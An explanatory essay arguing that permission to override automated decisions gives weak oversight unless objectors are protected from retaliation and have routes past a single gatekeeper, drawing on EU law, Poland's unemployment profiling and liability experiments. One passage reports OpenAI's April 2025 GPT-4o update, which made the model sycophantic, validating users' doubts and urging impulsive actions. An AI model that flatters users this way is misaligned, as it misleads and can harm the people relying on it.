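# Protected challenge to automated decisions: why permission to override is not enough

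## Automated decisions, overrides and the routes an objection can take

Protected challenge is an arrangement that lets people who work with automated decisions object to them, limits the negative consequences they can face for objecting, and guarantees that someone able to act will hear the objection. An automated decision is one that software makes or strongly influences through a recommendation. The software need not use AI; a fixed rule that withholds every payment to an overcrowded address also counts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the term in the same broad sense in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025).

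Recommendations belong in the definition because an organisation can truthfully report that a person signs every decision while software determines nearly all of them. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes in effect an automated one. It does not call every recommendation tool an automated decision-maker, but it wants organisations to presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on the tool. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, nobody disputed that software produced SCHUFA's scores. The question was whether a score counts as a decision, since a bank grants or refuses the loan. The court held that it does when the bank draws strongly on the score.

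### A fraud score that looks wrong

In an invented case, a caseworker in a benefits office opens a request for an emergency payment. Her screen shows a fraud score of 87 out of 100, and the software holds any payment that scores 80 or more. The claimant has moved twice in three months and opened a new bank account, a pattern common in past frauds. But a letter in the file from a women's refuge explains both the moves and the account. The caseworker thinks the score is wrong.

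The screen has a button marked "release payment", with a box for her reasons. If she pressed it, she would be attempting an override, which is a person's act of replacing, changing or refusing an automated decision. Her job description mentions the button, so she has formal permission. To have effective authority, she would also need to know what pushed the score up, have time to read the file and the skill to judge it, and be free from punishment afterwards.

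Public descriptions of real systems can blur the difference between permission to override and what happens in practice. The register entry for Avola, a tool for assessing eligibility for benefits, presents the software as decision support and gives the caseworker the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers, or the managers above them, may come to treat the output as objective. This criticism is based on the entry's wording, not on data about how often caseworkers defer to the software, but it identifies why caseworkers who are allowed to override the output may not do so.

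In the invented office, when a score is 80 or higher, the button sends a request to the caseworker's manager instead of releasing the money. The manager is therefore a gatekeeper, someone who must agree before the caseworker's challenge can take effect or go further. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a similar rule used by child-welfare services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decided whether a report about a child should lead to an investigation. Software estimated, among other things, the risk that the child would later be placed outside the home, and if any child in the report scored 18 or more, the call worker saw the label "mandatory screen-in". Call workers could follow the label on their own, but despite its wording they could also screen the report out if a supervisor approved.

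The manager, who is busy and no expert on the model, passes the file to a specialist reviewer in the fraud unit, who can see which facts raised the score and can settle the disagreement. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a similar step. It provides for a documented tie-breaker when two overseers disagree, or when a person disagrees with a system that reports high confidence, with senior management as the next resort. In the invented office, the reviewer and the executives take files only from managers, which makes the manager a single point of escalation. If the manager had not passed the file on, the objection would have ended there, no matter how good the reviewer was.

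While she waits, the caseworker notices four more refuge residents with payments on hold. Her objection is now about the model rather than one claimant. "Challenge" covers both, since it means any internal objection to a decision, from a question to a demand to stop. An override is one form of challenge. The specialist can clear the five files but cannot change the model. The executives who run the benefits programme can change it by raising the threshold, or they can send the model back to its developers or switch it off.

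A dissent channel is a formal route for disagreement that bypasses the objector's own managers. The name comes from American diplomacy. Under the 1998 text of the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual*, staff can use the Dissent Channel to reach senior officials, and anyone who retaliates against its users or leaks their identities can be disciplined. A 2023 directive at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets out a similar process for technical, legal and policy disputes. The agency expects staff to talk to their supervisor first. If that fails, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion", and a panel of colleagues who know the subject reviews it.

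Suppose the executives decline to act and the caseworker writes to a regulator. Some months later she gets a poor appraisal for slow work, and her manager gives the complex files she was good at to someone else. This may be retaliation, which is harm done to someone because they made a challenge. British sources call it detriment. The European Union's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), defines retaliation more narrowly, tying it to reports of breaches of certain EU rules, but its definition includes omissions and indirect harm. The directive prohibits demotion, transfer of duties and negative performance assessments, among other forms of retaliation.

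The word "because" makes the definition hard to apply. The caseworker probably was slower than her colleagues, since she read files that they passed without checking. A manager could give her slowness as the honest reason for the poor mark, or use it to hide another reason. She may also suffer a reputational penalty, with no entry on her record, if colleagues start to think of her as difficult. In that case she has no document to appeal against.

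### Four acts under one name

When an organisation says that staff can challenge the system, it may mean any of four acts, and permission for one does not include permission for the others.

Overriding one case changes the result for one person. The refuge resident gets her money, but the model stays the same, so the next woman with a new address and a new bank account will also score 87. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) reports the same limit for citizens who contest decisions about themselves. Its participants thought that individual contestation mainly serves the individual and has less potential to change the system. A caseworker has an advantage over a citizen because she sees many files, but she sees only those in her own queue.

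Someone who objects to the system as a whole is asking a person with power over the model to change it. This won't release anyone's payment today, and it requires evidence of a pattern across cases, whereas one letter from a refuge is enough to release one payment. Records of individual overrides can help show such a pattern. Under the EDPS checklist, institutions should log every override and analyse the log. Five overrides with the same recorded reason would begin to make a case against the model.

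Halting the system's use is more drastic but also quicker. Stop authority is the right to halt work immediately, without prior approval. The clearest example is in US offshore energy rules, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), which give all personnel the authority to stop work that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, "without fear of reprisal". Anyone who receives the order to stop must comply immediately. Work can resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility determines that the danger is absent or over, and that decision must be in writing. Because only the restart needs approval, a hesitant manager can delay the restart but not the stop.

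Applying this to an office takes some care, because a halted drill is usually safe, but halting a fraud score leaves the office to choose between paying every request unchecked and paying none until someone has read the files. The EDPS checklist nevertheless includes "stop-the-line" authority over an entire automated system, for operators who suspect a systemic fault, and lists it separately from the power to override single decisions. The caseworker in the example can override single decisions, subject to her manager, but has no authority to stop the system.

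Reporting to an outsider takes the matter beyond the organisation's control. The European Union directive distinguishes internal reporting, within the organisation, from external reporting, to a competent authority, and treats public disclosure separately. The route affects what the law protects and what a report can achieve, since a regulator has powers that a caseworker's managers lack. It may also change how colleagues see her, because they may take a letter to a regulator as an accusation even if it rests on the same five files as an override, which is part of her job.

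### Reviewing outputs and objecting to a launch

The caseworker works in the more familiar of two settings, where staff review the outputs of a system already in use. Organisations arrange this review in different ways. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. It uses a machine-learning model to pick out requests that may be fraudulent. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record published in December 2025, an employee reviews each request that the model rates as high-risk and approves or declines it. The employee does not see the risk rating or learn that the model sent the case. DWP also mixes in cases from a control group to guard against bias in the reviewer.

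The invented caseworker, by contrast, can see the score of 87. Hiding the score removes one source of pressure to agree with it, but an employee who cannot tell which cases the model chose is badly placed to notice if it keeps choosing the wrong ones. DWP uses statistics to check for this, running regular fairness assessments and comparing the model's referrals with the control group. From that comparison, it estimates that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. The employee therefore keeps a real say over the single case, but a challenge to the system would have to start with whoever reads the statistics.

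The other setting is a company that develops AI models, where staff object to a decision to train or release a model. Executives make that decision, but they give great weight to an automated test score or launch metric.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers had indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the reactions, seemed to like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the choice between these positive results and the testers' subjective impressions. The company relied on the positive results. Three days after the release, it began to withdraw the update because it had made the model sycophantic, so eager to please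 that it validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI later called its decision to launch "the wrong call" and committed itself to blocking launches on qualitative signals of this kind even when the metrics look good.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the testers feared for their jobs, and their remarks hardly amounted to a demand to stop. The company heard the remarks and discounted them. But as with the fraud score, a measurement conflicted with a person's judgement, and someone else decided between them.

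The benefits office makes automated decisions one claimant at a time, so staff can reverse them individually, and an auditor can calculate the override rate, the share of automated decisions that people change. A model launch reaches all users more or less at once, so an employee who objects has no single case to override. That leaves the three other acts: objecting to the model, trying to halt it, or going outside the organization. The evidence before a launch is also usually less concrete. The caseworker can point to a letter in a file, but a tester may have only an impression of how the model behaves and a forecast of how it will affect future users.

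### The thesis in four premises

This section examines the claim that formal permission to override automated decisions is not enough to produce oversight, and that people who object also need protection and more than one route for their objections. The claim rests on four premises.

1. Oversight depends on someone objecting. A person who watches the screen and always agrees with it leaves every outcome as the software made it.
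2. Objecting costs the objector more than silence does. The caseworker who lets the hold stand has followed the system. If she releases the payment and it turns out to be fraud, her name is on the release. The cost includes career risk, the chance that a challenge harms her job, pay, promotion or future employment.
3. Permission leaves that cost unchanged. A line in a job description makes the override allowable, and does nothing about the appraisal that follows it.
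4. A single gatekeeper lowers the chance that an objection succeeds. One busy, doubtful or self-interested manager is enough to end it.

A caseworker might put a value *b* on getting the claimant paid, think her objection has a probability *p* of succeeding, and expect objecting to leave her worse off by *c* than staying silent. If she weighed nothing else, she would object only when *p* × *b* > *c*. Permission to override raises *p* above zero but does not change *c*. A manager who turns away half of the objections that would otherwise have succeeded cuts *p* in half. Protection against retaliation lowers *c*, and a second route for objections raises *p*, so an organisation that supplies only one of them may find that its staff stay as quiet as before. People also object out of duty or anger, and few of them make this calculation.

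The inequality does not apply to a caseworker who believes the score. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would keep her from forming an objection, so protection would not lead her to object. Automation bias is the main rival explanation for why staff let a wrong output stand, and both explanations can hold in the same office, even for the same person on different days. Each of the four premises could also fail while the others hold, so they need examining in turn, starting with what makes a permitted override possible in practice.

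## Permission to override and the real ability to do so

Formal permission to override comes with the post. It is set out in a rule or job description, or provided as a button in the interface, so anyone can confirm it by reading a document or looking at a screen. Effective authority is the real ability to override, and it depends on the person and the occasion. A caseworker may have it in the morning, when she has ten files to read, and lose it by the afternoon, when fifty are still waiting. Even with information, time, skill and freedom from punishment, she lacks effective authority if she cannot take a step that changes the result.

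An organisation can permit overrides by adding one line to a manual. Giving staff effective authority to override takes time and training, and managers have to give up some control, so an employer may not do it unless the law requires it.

### What European law requires of overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green sorted 41 laws, guidance papers and other policies by the kind of human oversight they prescribe. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that staff must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh other information.

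The best-known restriction on decisions made by software alone is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. With several exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects for them. An employer could try to escape the rule by paying someone to approve every output. But in guidelines that *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) cites, European data protection authorities wrote that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". A reviewer who cannot change anything would therefore not count. However, the right in Article 22 belongs to the person the decision is about, so it does not protect a reviewer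 whose employer resents the change she makes.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, deals with overseers directly, though only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what it requires. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use and so prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people who do this work must be able to:

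- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances", so a high-risk system does not always need a stop button. Article 26(2) also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

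Together the two articles cover much of what effective authority requires, including information, skill and a means of intervening. They do not mention time or punishment, although a court could treat time as part of "support". It is unclear whether either article would prohibit a deployer from training an overseer, giving her a stop button and a written mandate, and then giving her a lower performance rating for using them. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues more broadly that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

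### Four conditions, and where fear belongs

Sterz and colleagues wanted a definition of effective oversight that would give such legal lists some structure. Starting from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, they argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

An overseer has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She lacks it if the stop button does not work, or if her workplace ignores overseers' actions by default. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

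Epistemic access means she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. Self-control means she can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Someone exhausted or numbed by a dull task may lack it. Fitting intentions mean she wants to reduce the risk. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job. Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three also make a person morally responsible for the result, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

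Fear of punishment does not fit neatly into this scheme. Sterz and colleagues separate options that only appear to exist from "merely unattractive but real options". For a caseworker who expects a bad appraisal if she overrides, an override is unattractive but real, so she keeps her causal power. She also has her knowledge and her self-control. On this definition she is morally responsible for the wrong output she lets through, but she lacks fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override, and who doubt that they could explain themselves well, may leave an output alone. They count this as a way in which accountability can spoil intentions, but give no data.

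The EDPS adopted the four conditions in its 2025 paper but replaced self-control with agency, the ability to override when appropriate. According to the paper, operators have agency only "if they do not fear implicit or explicit consequences" from their organisation for overriding. The EDPS expects this fear to be strongest where the system may later prove to have been right.

An employer that sees fear as a fault in the overseer's intentions will try to select and train better overseers. If fear is instead a lack of agency, the employer has to change how it treats people who override. The definition of effective authority used here follows the EDPS, because the caseworker in the example wants to do the job properly and her employer has made it against her interests to do so. However, the EDPS's sentence is weak evidence, because it is a regulator's statement of principle and its accompanying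 example is an experiment about loyalty to the employer, which is a different motive.

The conditions may also affect one another. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) compared overseers with a meaningful choice to overseers with none. Those without a choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. If the same happens in offices, a caseworker whose overrides never take effect may come to feel that she does not know enough to object.

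### Oversight as cover for a flawed system

Green objects to oversight policies themselves, not only to how badly employers implement them. He argues first that most research shows people to be poor overseers. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. Discretion does not solve the problem, since people who depart from an algorithm's advice usually make the result worse. Green acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, where call workers overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

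His second argument, which builds on the first, is that promising human oversight can make a bad system easier to introduce. When critics object to a tool with known faults, the agency that wants to use it promises that a person will make the final decision. The objection then loses its force, and the agency adopts the tool without fixing the faults.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that estimates a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing if they exercised discretion and received a list of the concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. If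 scores may only accompany decisions that judges would have reached anyway, courts have no reason to use them.

Oversight can also shift blame down to the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who attributed the error to a failed investigation rather than the technology. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

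The Detroit case complicates the premise that staff risk more by objecting than by staying silent, because the officers got into trouble for following the software. Which choice is riskier depends on which mistakes come to light and whom the organisation blames for them. In the invented benefits office, a payment released to a fraudster appears in the accounts under the caseworker's name, while a payment wrongly withheld from a woman in a refuge may not be recorded at all. A wrongful arrest that reaches national television has the opposite effect, making it riskier to follow the software.

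Green's evidence concerns judgements about single cases, because he defines human oversight as what a person does when an algorithm produces a prediction. He would rather agencies justified a tool in writing, and submitted that justification to public review, before using it. Staff who object to a whole system could supply material for such a review. His first argument is the more difficult one for anyone who wants to protect overrides, because protection might only produce more bad overrides.

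### Poland's unemployment profiles

Advisers in Poland's public employment offices had clear permission to override the profiling system used there from 2014 to 2019, but they hardly ever did. The system followed a simple set of rules and did not use machine learning. The labour ministry began work on it in 2012, when more than two million people were registered as unemployed and money for training and job schemes was scarce.

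The adviser interviewed each unemployed person and completed a form with 24 questions. The software took eight answers, including age, gender and education, from existing records, and the adviser entered the other 16. Answers earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The software weighted the points, combined them into one total for "distance from the labour market" and another for readiness to enter or return to it, and compared these with fixed cut-offs. It then recommended one of three profiles:

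- **Profile I** gave people help in finding a vacancy, plus a few other services if there was a good reason.
- **Profile II** opened the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. People who did not cooperate could lose all their entitlements.
- **Profile III** freed people from the duty to look for work but shut them out of the regular programmes. The special programmes open to them were hardly available anywhere.

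Jędrzej Niklas, a researcher on human rights and technology, puts the shares of the three profiles at 2, 65 and 33 per cent. About a third of the unemployed therefore lost access to most programmes, and according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, they could not appeal against their profile.

Officials set the points to divide the unemployed into target proportions, not by forecasting anyone's chances of finding work. The target in an internal ministry report was 20, 60 and 20 per cent, and officials tried versions of the formula on pilot data until the results came close. They later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15. The ministry estimated that this change would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people.

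Advisers had the final choice of profile. They had to justify changing the recommended profile but not accepting it, and Niklas reports that the rules made changes difficult. According to early figures in *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, advisers changed the profile in just under 1 in 100 cases. Other figures are higher, but still below 4 per cent.

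AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason and mentions fear of repercussions from supervisors. The EDPS lists heavy workloads, too little training, a lack of clear guidance on when and how to override, and results that were hard to check against an individual's circumstances. It adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

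This is the best evidence in the case that permission is not enough. Some advisers feared their managers, and some managers feared the authorities above them. A promise not to punish advisers would have done little in an office whose manager still expected to get in trouble for every changed profile. Where managers prohibited changes outright, fear is not needed to explain the result, because the managers had withdrawn a permission that the national rules granted.

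Some advisers avoided the formal override by adjusting the answers they entered so that the software would recommend the profile they wanted. These cases look like agreement in the statistics. The advisers had some real ability to change the result without using their formal permission, and they had clearly not accepted the formula's judgement. They may have been hiding their disagreement from a manager, or they may have found it quicker to change an answer on the form than to give a justification.

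The profiling ended for another reason. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in statute which personal data the system could use, and a later government withdrew the system.

### When staff side with the employer

Employers can influence overrides by means other than fear. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran field experiments with 1,400 professionals on decisions in human resources and credit lending. According to the EDPS's account of Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), some participants received recommendations from an AI system and others decided without them. The experiments used two systems, only one of which was designed to mitigate bias. The study also included interviews and workshops.

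The researchers found no tendency for people to follow the fair system's recommendations more often than the unfair system's. They would have expected one if people corrected biased software. They also found that employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness, whether those interests were explicit or only implied.

The EDPS describes this as a reluctance to defy the organisation's goals. That may be right, but by the EDPS's account the study varied the recommendations and not the consequences of rejecting them, so it cannot show that participants were afraid. They may have agreed with the company or thought their job was to serve it. In the inequality *p* × *b* > *c*, such an employee puts a low value *b* on the fair result, so lowering the cost *c* of objecting would not make her object. Sterz and colleagues would call this a lack of fitting intentions. To get her to object,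 an employer would have to change what it asks of staff, for instance by telling them that a fair decision counts as good work even when it is less profitable.

### What a low override rate can show

In Spain, police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases, according to an external audit that the EDPS cites. The Spanish and Polish figures do not by themselves confirm that staff are afraid to object, as three invented offices illustrate. Each office handles 10,000 automated decisions and its staff change 100 of them, an override rate of 1 per cent.

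| Office | Wrong outputs | Errors that staff notice | Outputs that staff change | Errors left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is accurate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Staff miss most errors | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| Staff see errors but rarely act | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

If staff never change a correct output, the override rate is the share of outputs that are wrong, times the share of those errors that staff notice, times the share of noticed errors that they act on. The first office has 1% × 100% × 100%, the second 10% × 10% × 100%, and the third 10% × 100% × 10%. Protection against retaliation could make a large difference only in the third office, and even there it would fail if staff held back because of paperwork or loyalty.

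Poland's low override rate does not fit well with the most benign explanation, that the system was accurate. The two versions of the formula disagreed about more than a tenth of the unemployed. If people's needs stayed the same while the ministry changed its targets, the two versions could not both have been right about those people, so at least one must have put more than 5 per cent of all the unemployed in the wrong profile. If advisers changed fewer than 4 per cent of profiles under both versions, they let some wrong ones stand, though we cannot tell from these figures whether they noticed.

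Automation bias can stop people from noticing errors even when they have nothing to fear. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The experiment presumably put nobody's career at risk. Training is only a partial remedy. Green reports that automation bias persists even after people are explicitly told to verify the system.

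Fear is also an unlikely cause among people who use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Many of these users are supervising an agent on their own work and could refuse a step without displeasing anyone. Agents often ask the user to approve an action before they continue, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of automation erodes the skills an overseer needs, which would mean that overseers notice fewer errors over time.

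Heavy workload has a similar effect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. In Poland, a shortage of time could have led advisers to notice fewer errors and to act on fewer of those they noticed, since only a change required a justification.

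Poor information also prevents reviewers from noticing errors, although giving them more information may not help. The EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians in which incorrect treatment recommendations made the clinicians' choices less accurate when the recommendations came with limited but easily understood explanations. A reviewer may therefore say she has all the information she needs and still miss errors because of that information.

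To tell these causes apart, an organisation first needs an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong, from people who decide a random sample of cases without seeing its output. It also needs to know what reviewers think at three points. For example, the caseworker records her own judgement before she sees the fraud score, tells a researcher in confidence whether she believes the score once she has seen it, and then makes the official decision. If she thought the claim was genuine and changes her mind on seeing the score, the software has influenced her, and the independent estimate helps to show whether it misled her. If she still disagrees in confidence but lets the hold stand, something other than automation bias is stopping her from overriding it.

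That obstacle could be fear, paperwork, a manager who refuses requests, or loyalty. Records of time per case and refused requests would help identify it, as would changing one condition at a time. If overrides rise when the office removes the box for giving reasons, while managers can still see who made each change, paperwork was part of the problem. If they rise only when managers can no longer see the names, fear is the more likely cause. To detect loyalty, the researcher would have to ask separately whether the result is fair to the claimant and whether the office should want it anyway.

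Existing differences between offices can help too. Local governments ran the Polish employment offices, and only some managers discouraged changes. Comparing override rates in offices with similar clients and caseloads would show how much the managers mattered. An unusual number of people scoring just on one side of a cut-off would suggest that advisers were adjusting their answers to get a different profile.

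The direction of overrides can also help distinguish excessive trust in the software from fear of blame. A caseworker who trusts the software too much should accept wrong holds and wrong releases alike. One who fears blame should be more willing to stop a payment the software would release than to release one it has stopped, because only releasing a stopped payment can leave her responsible for a fraud. Green reports a lopsided pattern among judges in several US jurisdictions, who frequently override recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead. Fear of blame for a released defendant's next crime would produce that pattern, but so would a sincere belief that the software is too lenient. Since fear could explain these frequent overrides, a high override rate does not rule it out.

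## What an override costs the person who makes it

A caseworker who doubts a fraud score has only partial evidence and is rarely certain that the score is wrong. She may face consequences whether she accepts a wrong score or rejects a right one. A small model illustrates how those consequences affect her choice, though its numbers are invented and few people at work calculate like this.

Let *q* be the probability, in her judgement, that the output is wrong. If she follows a wrong output, she loses *a*, which includes blame, the work of correcting the mistake and her own regret. If she overrides a right one, she loses *c*. Any override, right or wrong, also costs her *k* in effort and friction, such as the time to read the file, the box for reasons and her manager's irritation. (The earlier inequality *p* × *b* > *c* used *c* for the whole cost of objecting. This model splits that cost into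 *c* and *k*.)

On average, following the output costs her *q* × *a*, and overriding it costs (1 − *q*) × *c* + *k*. She overrides only if following costs more, which means only if

*q* > (*c* + *k*) / (*a* + *c*).

The right-hand side is her threshold, or how likely an error must seem before she acts.

| Whose costs | *a* | *c* | *k* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker who pays heavily for a wrong override | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
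| Worker who pays equally for either mistake | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Worker who pays more for following an error | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Employer | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |

A worker with a threshold of 1 never overrides, because no probability exceeds 1. The employer in the last row loses 10 from a followed error and 1 from a needless override, so it wants staff to override when the chance of error exceeds about 9 per cent. Overriding at such a low threshold can reduce the employer's losses even though most of the outputs would be right. For example, if 100 outputs each have a one in ten chance of being wrong, the employer loses about 100 from ten errors if staff follow them all, but about 90 from needless overrides if staff override them all.

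Permission to override removes any penalty for breaking a ban, but otherwise leaves *a*, *c* and *k* unchanged. Even if the employer repeats in every training session that staff may overrule the system, a worker who faces the same penalty for wrongly following it as for wrongly overruling it will still follow an output that she thinks is as likely to be wrong as right.

Suppose the employer promises that nobody will suffer for a mistaken override made in good faith, and keeps the promise. Then *c* falls to zero, and the worker's threshold becomes *k* / *a*. For the worker whose penalty equalled her possible gain, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.2, which is a large improvement but still more than twice what the employer wants. For the worker who faced a penalty of 10, it stays at 1, because the friction of an override uses up everything she could gain from it. Whenever *k* is at least as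 large as *a*, the threshold is at least 1 whatever the value of *c*.

If she isn't blamed for following the system and feels no regret, *a* is zero, and even perfect protection won't make her override, because she has nothing to gain. An employer that has removed *c* would need to cut *k* as well, or give her a reason to care about the errors she lets through. It could audit a sample of accepted outputs and discuss the mistakes with staff, or give credit for correct overrides, which has the same effect in the formula as raising *a*. Penalties for accepted errors can also be too high. With *c* at 1 and *k* at 0.2, any *a* above 12.2 puts her threshold below the employer's, and she starts to override too often.

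Even if nobody is hostile to overrides, *c* can exceed *a*, because both are averages over mistakes that are noticed and mistakes that are not. Suppose an employer gives staff the same penalty of 10 for either mistake, but notices every bad override and only one in ten of the errors that staff let through. Then *c* is 10 and *a* is 1. The benefits office has this imbalance because wrongly released payments are easier to trace than wrongly withheld ones.

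*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) offers a related economic model. It treats a recommendation as a default and assumes that departing from it has a downside for the user, perhaps because doing so invites an audit. The software then changes what people want to do as well as what they believe, and they respond to it too strongly. Someone in this position may appear to have automation bias even though she can see that the output is doubtful.

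### Do people blame the override more?

The thesis assumes that people get more blame for overriding a correct output than for following a wrong one. In most direct tests of this assumption, members of the public judge an invented malpractice case involving a doctor.

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with a higher rating meaning less blame. For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice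 Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with new samples in the United States and Germany.

| AI's advice and physician's decision | Tobia and colleagues, US public | Tacconelli and colleagues, US public | Tacconelli and colleagues, German public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
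| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

The American public rated physicians who rejected the software's standard advice lower than those who accepted it, by 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 points in 2023. For unusual advice, the gap was much smaller, at 0.54 points in 2020 and 0.13 in 2023, and the German public rated rejecting it slightly higher than accepting it. Tacconelli and colleagues treat the two responses to unusual advice as equivalent, although their test would have missed a difference of up to half a standard deviation.

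A physician who rejects standard advice departs from both the software and normal practice, so those figures mix two kinds of blame. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose separates the two. In the 2020 results, a physician's rating was 1.22 points lower if the software had advised the other dose, and this held for both doses. In the 2023 American results, the difference was 0.42 points. Contradicting the software therefore lowered ratings by itself, but only by about a third as much in the later sample.

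German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians. The physicians were more lenient than the public, but they too rated rejecting standard advice lower than accepting it (5.31 against 6.03). This suggests that the penalty isn't confined to people who know little about medicine.

The result for standard advice is the most relevant to the caseworker in the invented office. Her office normally holds such payments, so if she releases one and is wrong, she will have gone against both the software and normal practice.

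In a radiology experiment, overriding a correct AI output hurt the radiologist's case much more than agreeing with a wrong one helped it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed and the story did not mention AI, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient. The share was 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

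Some participants also learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says people who know that AI makes errors also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. But in the model, the drop in the share siding with the patient is a fall in *a*, which is what staff lose by following a wrong output. Publishing error rates may therefore reduce what staff lose by making either mistake without closing the gap between the two.

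A later experiment by members of the same group varied how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan only once, with the flag already visible, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. The second reading lowers *c*, the penalty for a mistaken override, but it takes time and so raises *k*.

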